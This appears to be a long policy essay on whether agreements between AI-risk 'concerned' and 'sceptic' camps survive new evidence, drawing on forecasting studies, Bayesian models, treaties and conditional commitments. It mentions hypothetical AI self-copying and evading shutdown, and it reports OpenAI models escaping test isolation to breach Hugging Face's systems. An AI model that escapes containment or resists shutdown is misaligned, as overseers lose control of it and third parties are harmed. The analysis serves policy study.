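So the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes less than half the probability the experts did. But over all 38 questions, which also covered climate, energy and weapons, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts were on their own subjects. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. These wider results weaken the case a concerned negotiator might make for putting less trust in the sceptics' low forecasts of catastrophe.

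People who made accurate short-term forecasts did not tend towards either high or low estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So an observer could not use these results to decide whether the concerned or the sceptics are more likely to be right about extinction.

A reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the 2023 study argued that if a long argument for AI risk fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, this is strong evidence against the argument. The reader added that superforecasters have little to lose by changing their minds, whereas people who work on AI safety may want to believe that their work is vital. The accuracy check weakens the first point, because the superforecasters' general record did not help them foresee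 how fast AI would improve, but it does not weaken the point about motives.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the present trend. But the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. An agreement that relies on a panel's median forecast may therefore rest on better forecasts than one that relies on a single adviser.

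The next results will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would again surprise the superforecasters more, but the first results give little reason to think it would settle the dispute over catastrophe.

### Why the same evidence can drive people apart

In standard theory, two people who start with very different forecasts will eventually agree if they see the same long series of observations, neither has ruled out the truth, and both know what the observations mean. In practice, people often disagree about what observations mean, especially when the subject is new, so more evidence may not settle a dispute about facts.

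The participants in the 2023 study disagreed about this even within their own groups. Ten of the 22 said they would raise their forecasts of catastrophe if explosive economic growth occurred, eight said they would lower theirs and four said they would not change theirs. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very capable AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

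The METR question had a similar problem. Most of the sceptics would become more worried if testers found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Some of the concerned would become less worried, since the finding would mean that testers had caught the danger early and governments might respond. Others would become more worried, because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected.

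People may also imagine different events when they hear the same question. If asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who thinks AI is dangerous might picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a trivial incident that meets the wording of the question. Their estimates of how far the event would change their views would then be about different events. A more precise question would reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

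*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even a tiny doubt about what evidence means can prevent agreement. In its model, there are two possible states of the world and people see a long series of public signals. They know the signals are informative but aren't certain how often each would appear in each state.

Suppose regulators test AI models for many years and 60% of them fail. Kate and Leo both start by thinking that advanced AI is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Kate thinks a 60% failure rate is four times more likely if AI is dangerous than if it is safe, so she raises her probability that it is dangerous to 80%. Leo thinks dangerous AI would fail nearly every test, and that a 60% rate is four times as likely if AI is safe and the tests are too sensitive, so he lowers his to 20%.

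More tests won't settle the disagreement, because they would only make Kate and Leo surer that the rate is 60%, which both already believe. They would agree on how many of next year's models will fail and still disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

Kate and Leo start out reading the tests very differently, but Acemoglu and colleagues found that a much smaller difference can be enough to produce lasting disagreement. Whatever two people believe about the signals, some vanishingly small doubt about those beliefs would make both almost certain that they will end up disagreeing substantially. Each expects to learn the truth but thinks the other probably won't.

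Whether a small doubt has this effect depends on how people treat very surprising observations. If they consider large surprises almost impossible, as a bell curve implies, they will still come close to agreeing, but they may not if they consider such surprises merely uncommon. People forecasting a technology without precedent seem more likely to be in the second group.

More evidence of the same kind can even make people less convinced. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president deciding whether to promote a professor. A colleague tells her that one journal publishes only exceptional work. Five papers in that journal would impress her more than three, but 2,000 would make her doubt what her colleague said about the journal. Similarly, inspectors who found nuclear residue at three sites in a country would suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they found it everywhere, they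 would suspect that their instruments were faulty.

A few reports of dangerous behaviour in AI safety tests might worry sceptics. But if a laboratory reported danger in every model it examined, including weak ones, sceptics might decide that its tests were faulty. People already concerned about AI risk might read the same reports as proof that the problem is universal.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that people can come close to agreeing for a long time before they move apart. Early evidence is coarse, and people who differ only slightly about its meaning read it the same way. Later, they start to rely on finer details, which they read differently. Two camps that have drawn closer for several years may therefore stop converging.

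The theory describes people who reason perfectly about an endless series of observations. Real negotiators see far less evidence and have careers, allies and reputations to protect, so they may agree less often than the theory predicts. But their disagreements about what evidence means are easier to find before it arrives, when nobody knows whom it will favour, so adversarial collaborators try to settle in advance which results would move each side.

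A negotiator can do the same by naming a possible test result and asking each party what it would then forecast. If both forecasts would move in the same direction, the test may bring the parties closer, but it can also widen the gap if one side moves much further, as with the METR question. If the forecasts would move in opposite directions, running the test will probably make the agreement harder to keep.

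## Whether factual agreements break sooner than moral ones

An agreement between people with different forecasts looks easier to break than one between people with different values, because new evidence can push forecasts apart. But the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, lasted thirty years even though it rested on disputed forecasts. That is as long as the US Supreme Court's agreement not to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, a question of values, lasted.

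### Why they might break sooner

Opposed forecasts of the same event cannot both be right, so evidence for one side's reason weakens the other's. Sunstein's supporters of a law on endangered species have reasons that don't conflict in this way. Some believe people have obligations to nature, while others value species as sources of medicine, and what biologists learn about medicines has no bearing on whether those obligations exist.

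This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the opposition between the two sides' reasons matters much less than how often each reason fails. If each reason has a 5% chance of failing in any year, an agreement that needs both has a 36% chance of lasting ten years when the reasons are unrelated, and a 35% chance when they are opposed and so never fail together. If the yearly chance of failure is 1%, an agreement on two unrelated reasons has an 82% chance of lasting that long. People rarely give up a belief in obligations to nature, whereas AI forecasts change every few months, so the case that factual agreements are more fragile rests mainly on how quickly the beliefs behind them change. Even then, a changed forecast removes a party's reason only if it crosses the threshold at which that party would decide differently.

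People can also check a dated forecast publicly once its date passes, which they can't do with a belief in obligations to nature. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, so a legislator who relied on it could easily be embarrassed if events don't keep to its schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, have already checked its early predictions. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

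An agreement is probably most fragile when the two sides expect the policy to have opposite effects. Some supporters of the testing agency discussed earlier thought it would slow the release of AI models, and others thought it would speed releases up. Within a few years, one side would probably see from the pace of releases that it had been wrong.

Finally, a side that turns out to be right needs its partner less. Suppose the concerned accept a duty to report AI accidents because the sceptics will not vote for anything stronger. If an accident then killed thousands of people, the concerned could probably find enough votes for a pause without the sceptics. If twenty years passed without a serious accident, the sceptics might find enough votes to repeal the duty. Either outcome would end the compromise, but after an accident the reporting duty would probably survive as part of a stricter law.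 A negotiator who mainly wants to keep some rules in place should therefore worry more about a long period without accidents.

### Why they might last as long

Some forecasts take so long to test that disagreements about them can persist like moral ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, answering even the best short-term question was likely to close very little of the gap between forecasts of extinction risk. Most legislators who disagree about what will happen by 2100 will have left office long before anyone can tell who was right.

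A sceptic's reason may also be a causal claim rather than a dated forecast. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, the core of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that people have many chances to intervene between the two. An impressive laboratory result does not refute this, and a disappointing new model does not support it much. Critics could complain that this makes the view hard to test, but Narayanan and Kapoor do name a development that would count against it. In a footnote to their joint essay with the *AI 2027* team, Asterisk quotes them as saying that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

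The same events can also favor both sides. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say it was mostly wrong about the effects on society, which Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast. Each camp could take that record as support for its own way of thinking.

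Moral views are less stable than the comparison assumes. In equality law, Sunstein's own example, the US Supreme Court let states punish gay sex in 1986, reversed itself in 2003 and required every state to allow same-sex marriage in 2015. Gallup found that Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. Most people's forecasts of extinction will probably change more slowly.

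The agreement about *Roe*, by contrast, broke because the Court's membership changed. In 1992 three justices who had doubts about the original decision voted to keep its central rule, largely out of respect for precedent, and two others joined them because they thought the rule was right. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, after presidents had appointed new justices who shared neither reason. No evidence had refuted anybody, and hardly anybody had changed their mind. An agreement on values can therefore end when the people who made it leave, and so can an agreement on forecasts.

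People can also replace a reason that they have lost. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio. After Jonas Salk's vaccine succeeded in 1955, the charity had a national network of volunteers but little polio left to fight, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects. Support for an AI reporting duty could find new reasons in a similar way. A sceptic might vote for the duty out of concern about fraud and later value it for its accident statistics. The officials who run it would want to keep their jobs, and companies that had already paid to comply might want newer competitors to do the same.

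This kind of durability is useful only to people who like the rule. A sceptic who expects an agency to outlive its purpose has a good reason not to vote to create it.

### What happens to a treaty when its members learn

Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph (2008) studied a related question about climate treaties in *Learning and International Environmental Agreements*. They compared how well countries do if they learn how much harm emissions cause before they join, after they join, or not until later, and concluded that the prospect of learning generally reduces what a treaty achieves.

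An example with invented figures shows why this can happen. Twenty identical countries can each make one cut in emissions, at a cost of $19 billion. Each cut benefits every country by either $2 billion or $10 billion, with equal chances, so the average is $6 billion. No country would make a cut alone, since even $10 billion is less than the cost. Members of a treaty make their cuts if their combined benefit from each cut is more than $19 billion.

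If nobody learns the true benefit until after the cuts, the treaty has exactly four members. Four countries together expect $24 billion from each cut, but three expect only $18 billion and would make no cuts. Each of the four therefore stays, since leaving would end the cuts. A fifth country has no such reason to join, because it benefits from the four members' cuts without making its own.

If the countries learn the benefit first, two members are enough when the benefit is $10 billion, but ten are needed when it is $2 billion. Average membership rises from four to six, but the world gains less because the treaty has the fewest members when cuts are most valuable.

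The result is even worse if countries join first and learn before they act. Ten members would be enough to make the treaty work whether the benefit was high or low, but each would expect $41 billion from staying and $45 billion from leaving. This is because the other nine would still make their cuts whenever the benefit was high. Only a treaty of two is stable, and its members act only if the benefit is high.

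| When countries learn the benefit | Members | Expected gain to the world |
|---|---|---|
| After the cuts | 4 | $404 billion |
| Before joining | 2 or 10 | $286 billion |
| After joining, before the cuts | 2 | $181 billion |

Countries may also learn which of them climate change will hurt most. Before they know, each can expect to gain from a treaty, but once they find out, those that will be hurt less have a reason to leave. Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin showed this in a three-country model in 1998. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (2012), Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo extended the analysis to any number of countries and found that the harm from learning depends on what the uncertainty is about. They also proposed payments among members that would reduce the harm and could even make learning an advantage.

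These models fit a treaty among governments or a pledge among AI companies better than a national law, which nobody can decline to join. Under these models, governments and companies have a reason to sign early. Companies might agree to limit the speed of their research while none of them knows who will be ahead in two years, but a company that had already pulled ahead would be much less willing.

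The example is weaker evidence about the concerned and the sceptics, because its countries share a single forecast and read the news in the same way. Sceptics who put the risk from AI at 0.12% would not join a costly treaty on their current beliefs, so new evidence may be the only way to bring them in. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a country leaves whenever it would gain by leaving, without considering its reputation or its trade with the other members.

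### Which beliefs hold an alliance together

Political scientists have used the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the late 1980s, to study how long policy alliances last. The framework divides the beliefs of people who try to influence policy into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much weight to give liberty or equality. Policy core beliefs concern one area of policy and include whose welfare matters there, how serious the problem is, what causes it and what kind of remedy is best. Secondary beliefs are about details such as budgets or the performance of one programme.

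Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected people to form coalitions around policy core beliefs and to give up secondary beliefs first. In a major controversy, they expected allies and opponents to stay the same for a decade or more.

The advocacy coalition framework does not sort beliefs by whether they concern facts or values. Beliefs about how serious a problem is and what causes it are largely factual, yet they belong to the policy core, along with people's priorities. On this view, a belief that AI could destroy civilisation would be about as hard to give up as a belief about whose welfare counts. A forecast that a certain kind of AI will arrive in 2028 would be secondary, and people could revise it without changing sides. The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates several times and stayed in the same camp.

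There is fairly good evidence that coalitions are stable. Jenkins-Smith, Gilbert St. Clair and Brian Woods (1991), in *Explaining Change in Policy Subsystems*, analysed testimony to the US Congress about offshore oil drilling between 1969 and 1987. They found lasting coalitions, although some participants, notably government agencies, moved between them. Matthew Zafonte and Sabatier (2004) found long-lived coalitions in testimony about car pollution from 1963 to 1989. The evidence is more mixed on whether allies agree more on the policy core than on the details.

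People who testify to Congress for twenty years are probably more committed than most, so these studies may make alliances look more stable than they are. The studies also describe alliances among people who see a problem in roughly the same way, whereas an agreement between the concerned and the sceptics would join opposing coalitions. Sabatier and Christopher Weible argued in 2007 that such agreements usually need a "hurting stalemate", in which both sides find the present situation unacceptable and neither expects to win elsewhere. If they are right, the agreement is in danger as soon as one side thinks it can win alone, whether because of new evidence or an election.

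### Three agreements about dangerous technology

A few well-known cases cannot settle whether factual agreements are more fragile than moral ones, because people remember the agreements that mattered, and those that collapsed within months mostly left little record. But cases can show what ended or changed an agreement.

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers to put off some of the first experiments with it, in case they created new diseases. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the meeting's advice into rules that banned some experiments and required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria for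 others. Scientists disagreed sharply about whether the rules were needed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon called the whole alarm a mistake.

The agreement loosened quickly. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be made to cause an epidemic. Researchers also put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found little danger. The NIH relaxed the rules at the end of 1978 and several more times by 1982.

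Evidence was much of the reason the rules on recombinant DNA research were relaxed, but professional and commercial interests also favored relaxing them. Nearly everyone who judged the evidence belonged to a profession that wanted to do the experiments. By 1978 the new company Genentech had used the method to make human insulin, and scientists had lobbied successfully against stricter laws in Congress. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that these pressures explain the relaxation better than the evidence does, and that the experts at Falmouth considered too narrow a set of dangers. Either way, the side that feared the research lost its restrictions within a few years. The NIH committee that oversaw the rules lasted until 2019 because it took on the review of gene therapy.

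In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, two dozen countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. The United States had wanted to eliminate them almost entirely, and the European Community had at first favoured little more than a cap on production. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 but had not yet proved its cause.

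The proof came within months of the signing. Measurements from aircraft linked the ozone hole to chlorine, and in March 1988 a large scientific panel reported that ozone was falling over the northern hemisphere too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced within days that it would stop making them. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996.

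Evidence decided the timing, but it could do so because the parties' interests allowed it. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay to comply. The sceptics lost the argument, but complying cost them less than they had feared, so they had no strong reason to leave. In 2016 the members extended the treaty beyond its original purpose to cover hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that barely harm ozone but warm the climate.

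The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's nuclear missiles. Its American supporters predicted that such defences would fail against a large attack and lead the Soviet Union to build more missiles. Other Americans wanted the defences but could see that Congress would not pay for many, since it had nearly refused to fund them in 1969. Soviet leaders, by most accounts, feared that the Americans would win a race to develop the technology.

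President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended six months later. He argued that the danger now came from terrorists and from hostile states with a few missiles. There was evidence for this. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and that year a commission under Donald Rumsfeld had warned that a hostile state could, within about five years, develop a missile able to reach the United States.

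None of that refuted the original forecast, which was about a large attack. Nor was it clear that the defences worked, since two of the first three attempts to intercept a missile in flight had failed. In September 2000 President Bill Clinton had seen nearly the same evidence and left the decision to his successor. The main difference was power. The Soviet Union no longer existed, Russia was too weak to do much in response to a withdrawal, and an American government that had long disliked the treaty had won an election and could use the new forecasts to argue for leaving it.

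In all three cases, evidence changed an agreement most when it also suited people with the power to act. The DNA rules changed fastest, and in that case the sceptics were the experts the government consulted. AI companies are in a similar position because they employ many of the experts on their own systems. If early tests look reassuring, safety rules may loosen faster than the evidence justifies.

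### The joint essay a year later

The joint essay of November 2025 allows a more direct test, because its forecasts and policies came from the same people at the same time. However, it is recent, and nobody signed anything binding.

The forecast that has fared worst is that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician worked on with an AI, appeared more than two years before that date. The mathematician's involvement means the discovery may not count as independent, but this is a weak defence of the forecast, which predicted that early 2029 would look much like 2025.

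Results outside mathematics are more mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that when they had the best AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. The researchers see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check, such as a proof, and open-ended ones. The essay's forecast that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years is consistent with that gap. Its forecast that AI may still fail at booking a flight at the end of 2029 remains open.

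The two camps have split over another shared forecast, that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* camp had only barely agreed to it, after moving its dates later during 2025, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made their timelines slightly shorter again.

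The large change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the version of their model that predicted the fastest progress had given this less than a 4% chance.

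They think there is a 35% to 65% chance that AI close to the essay's definition of strong AGI will arrive before 2028, and the chance that it arrives before 2029 must be at least as high. At least some of them could probably no longer sign the forecast they accepted a year earlier.

Kapoor and colleagues published their essay on the same day, 10 November 2026, two days before the joint essay's first anniversary. They too expect capabilities to advance quickly, but they do not expect quick effects on society.

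The camps also read the same evidence differently. Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI does at each level of automation. By extending the trend, Lifland and colleagues arrived at late 2027 for AI that can replace all human researchers. Narayanan denied that the chart shows this. He pointed to programming, where many companies now have AI write almost all their code but still need engineers and deliver software only moderately faster. He expects that even if AI does every task people can specify, they will still have essential, hard-to-define work between those tasks.

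The policies have lasted better than the forecasts. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed new rules for the leading AI companies. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supported three of them: compulsory risk assessments, testing by governments or licensed outsiders, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. These go further than the joint essay's call for transparency and audits, but in the same direction.

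| Shared policy in 2025 | The *AI 2027* camp in 2026 | Narayanan and Kapoor's camp in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and outside audits | Lifland wants them to be compulsory | Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* treats voluntary tests before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time |
| No rapid improvement in secret | AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would make all AI research public | Narayanan wants to regulate self-improvement that no longer involves people |
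| Alignment should not be the only safeguard | Lifland wants to hold back AI that could threaten human existence until people know how to build it safely | Kapoor and colleagues want many defences, above all a society that can withstand harm |

Beyond the shared list, the camps have moved apart. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. *AI 2040*, which members of the same group published in July, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

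Kapoor and colleagues accept that slower progress in AI capabilities can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe. They say these people share the AI industry's belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

The camps also differ on whether governments should be able to block the release of a model. Lifland says they should, though he expects many of the decisions to be contested. Narayanan and Kapoor call a government intervention "extraordinary", and therefore harder to justify, if it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies that did not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses the normal process of making law. A power to block a model because others might misuse it would meet at least the first two conditions.

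Another of Amodei's proposals might appeal to both Lifland and Narayanan. He suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland calls this helpful but too short, estimating that it would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by only about three and a half to five months. The waiting period could also provide one of the human checks that Narayanan wants. They would still disagree about its length, because for Lifland the delay itself is the benefit.

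Both camps kept supporting the shared policies through a year in which one camp's timelines shortened sharply, as they had through the longer timelines of 2025. The thresholds would lead us to expect this. People concerned about AI risk put it so far above the level needed to justify an audit law that moving the expected date by a few years doesn't change their support. Narayanan and Kapoor support the same law for reasons that don't depend on a date.

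The agreement has so far been tested only by a year of published essays, which is an easy test. Neither side has given up anything to maintain it or had to choose between keeping an audit law and winning something better. Late 2027 may be a harder test. If AI has replaced human researchers by then, Narayanan and Kapoor will face the development they say would count most against them. If it has not, the *AI 2027* team will have to explain another missed date to legislators it had urged to support a pause.

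## Writing terms that survive a change in the evidence

If new evidence can end an agreement, the parties can decide beforehand what they will do when it arrives. Two people who disagree about whether AI will soon be able to help a novice make a pathogen can agree on what companies must do if it can. Each can accept the terms because each expects their own forecast to be right. This is much harder for people who differ in their values. If one person believes we have obligations to nature and another doesn't, they cannot sign a contract that takes effect if the obligations turn out to exist, because no event would settle the matter.

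### Contingent contracts

In a contingent contract, some of the terms depend on a future event. *Betting on the Future* (Max Bazerman and James Gillespie, 1999) recommends such contracts to negotiators who are stuck because they expect different things. One of its examples is the US government's 1969 lawsuit against IBM for monopolising the computer market. The government expected IBM to keep its market share, while IBM expected competitors to reduce it. The case lasted thirteen years, until the government dropped it because IBM's share was plainly falling.

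Bazerman and Gillespie suggest that the two sides could have bet on IBM's future market share instead. If IBM still held 70% of the market in 1975, it would have paid a fine and sold some of its businesses. If its share had fallen to 50%, the government would have left it alone.

A bet also tests sincerity. A supplier who promises delivery in March but refuses any penalty for lateness probably doesn't expect to deliver in March. Likewise, an AI company that calls a danger impossible but refuses a duty that would apply only if the danger appeared probably doubts its own claim, though it may also fear that a faulty test will trigger the duty.

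*Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a negotiation in which such terms went wrong. A company offered an artist a royalty on each set of her designs it sold. The offer suggested that the company expected to sell only a few, which gave her little reason to spend much time on the work. A royalty would also have given the company a reason to market the sets less. They settled on a fixed fee. AI companies, too, can influence the event that a contract depends on, because they train the models and often run the tests.

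Negotiators do not always find these terms. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that people are most likely to write them when they explore their options thoroughly, and less likely when their concern for the relationship and their accountability to others are out of balance. Legislators who answer to angry supporters and have no tie to their opponents may well have this imbalance.

A safety law should make a duty conditional on an event when the duty would be worth more to both sides if the event happened. The law should not reward whichever side forecast better, as the IBM bet would have, since the public gains nothing from that.

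### The idea applied to AI

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of conditional commitments for AI in 2023, gave an early public account of them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, its developer must delay releasing or developing the model until certain protections are in place.

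His main example is a model whose advice would give a person with no special expertise a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that determined users could not get that advice and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model.

Karnofsky thought this could appeal both to people who expect the ability soon and to people who doubt it will ever come. The first group would expect strong protections before long, while the second would expect to pay for little more than some tests, so both have a good reason to sign. But a sceptic who signs only because they expect never to have to provide the protections may try to leave on the day the ability appears. A negotiator should therefore ask each party what they would want the day after that.

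### An agreement between 1% and 20%

Suppose Paul puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and Mara puts it at 20%. Both accept the figures from the earlier examples, in which a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the reporting duty costs $200 million and removes 5% of the risk, and the pause in training the most capable models costs $200 billion and removes 40%.

Mara wants the pause now and Paul doesn't. They agree to start the reporting duty today, and to begin a pause if a named laboratory finds, before the end of 2030, that an AI model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there while people try to shut it down. Paul gives this finding a 5% chance and would raise his forecast to 10% if it happened. Mara gives it a 50% chance and would raise hers to 32%. To be consistent, Paul must lower his forecast to about 0.5% if it doesn't happen, and Mara must lower hers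 to 8%.

| | Paul | Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of the laboratory's finding | 5% | 50% |
| Forecast after the finding | 10% | 32% |
| Net benefit of the reporting duty | $4.8 billion | $99.8 billion |
| Net benefit of a pause now | −$160 billion | $600 billion |
| Net benefit of a pause once the finding is in | $200 billion | $1,080 billion |
| Value today of the conditional pause | $10 billion | $540 billion |
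| Value today of the whole agreement | $14.8 billion | $639.8 billion |

The value of the conditional pause is its net benefit after the finding, multiplied by the chance of the finding. For Paul, that is 5% of $200 billion. (The table ignores the small overlap between the two duties.)

Mara gives up surprisingly little by accepting the conditional pause. An unconditional pause is worth only $60 billion more to her, because she thinks the laboratory will find something in most of the cases where a pause matters most. Paul gets a policy he thinks is worth having instead of one he thinks would waste $160 billion. Each would still sign after adopting all of the other's forecasts, so their reasons do not conflict.

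Now suppose the finding would move Paul only to 3%. On the day the pause began, he would think it was worth $80 billion less than it cost. But he gives the finding only a 5% chance, so today he counts this as an expected loss of $4 billion. The reporting duty is worth more than that to him, which leaves the whole agreement worth $0.8 billion. He would sign, and if the finding came, he would lobby for repeal.

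The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study mostly resemble this second Paul. None of the events described earlier would have raised their median forecast above 1%, well short of the pause's 5% threshold. A negotiator facing them needs either a stronger duty that is less burdensome than the pause, such as the ban on fully automated AI self-improvement, whose threshold is 0.1%, or an event that would worry them more.

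### What AI companies did with their commitments

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had adequate safeguards.

The commitment had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model would not help novices make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on the protections it had promised, including filters that block dangerous requests. Karnofsky had by then joined Anthropic to work on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that the filters would not have become so hard to evade without something very like the commitment. Also in May 2025, however, Anthropic narrowed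 its security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models from theft by sophisticated insiders.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, for three reasons (Anthropic 2026): its models had come close to some thresholds, but no one could tell whether they had crossed them; governments had become less interested in regulation; and one company could not meet the hardest requirements alone. For example, researchers at RAND, a think tank, had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, the world might be less safe.

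Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, gives another reason for it that matters to anyone drafting such terms. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them. He doesn't think Anthropic judged unreasonably, but he did not want to keep testing its judgement that way.

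Outsiders disagreed about the change. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were rather negative at first but became more positive. They point out that the earlier policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest weak promise to a strong one that a company won't keep. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

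OpenAI had loosened its own terms earlier. According to Fortune (2025), it had once said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it said it would consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

A year later OpenAI had to apply its terms. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached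 that level and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

These pauses suggest that companies will sometimes stop for safety, but each lasted two weeks or less and came only after a model had escaped or evidence had accumulated that it could do serious damage. Karnofsky predicted in February that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and nothing since has refuted that. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, so it was changing its rules while a model was reaching the limit they set.

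### Which event

The drafters of a conditional agreement have to choose an event that both sides can recognise, and the events that are easiest to recognise tend to come last. An accident that kills fifty people is hard to deny, but terms that take effect only after it can't prevent those deaths. A laboratory result comes earlier but is easier to dispute.

Karnofsky describes several ways to test whether a model gives people this weapons ability, and the more convincing tests take longer. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and see whether they could make a weapon, but nobody can do that safely. Researchers can instead set people similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials or, more quickly, ask the model questions about biology. The quick tests are easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous.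 Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

A drafter can allow for this with a buffer, so that the stronger duty begins when tests suggest the ability is near. The buffer protects Mara, but it makes false alarms more likely, which matters a great deal to a sceptic like Paul. Someone who thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a model will really have the ability, but a 2% chance that a test will wrongly report it, would put the expected cost of a $200 billion duty at about $4 billion, nearly all of it from false alarms. Requiring a second laboratory to repeat the result would probably do more to persuade that person than reducing the cost of the duty.

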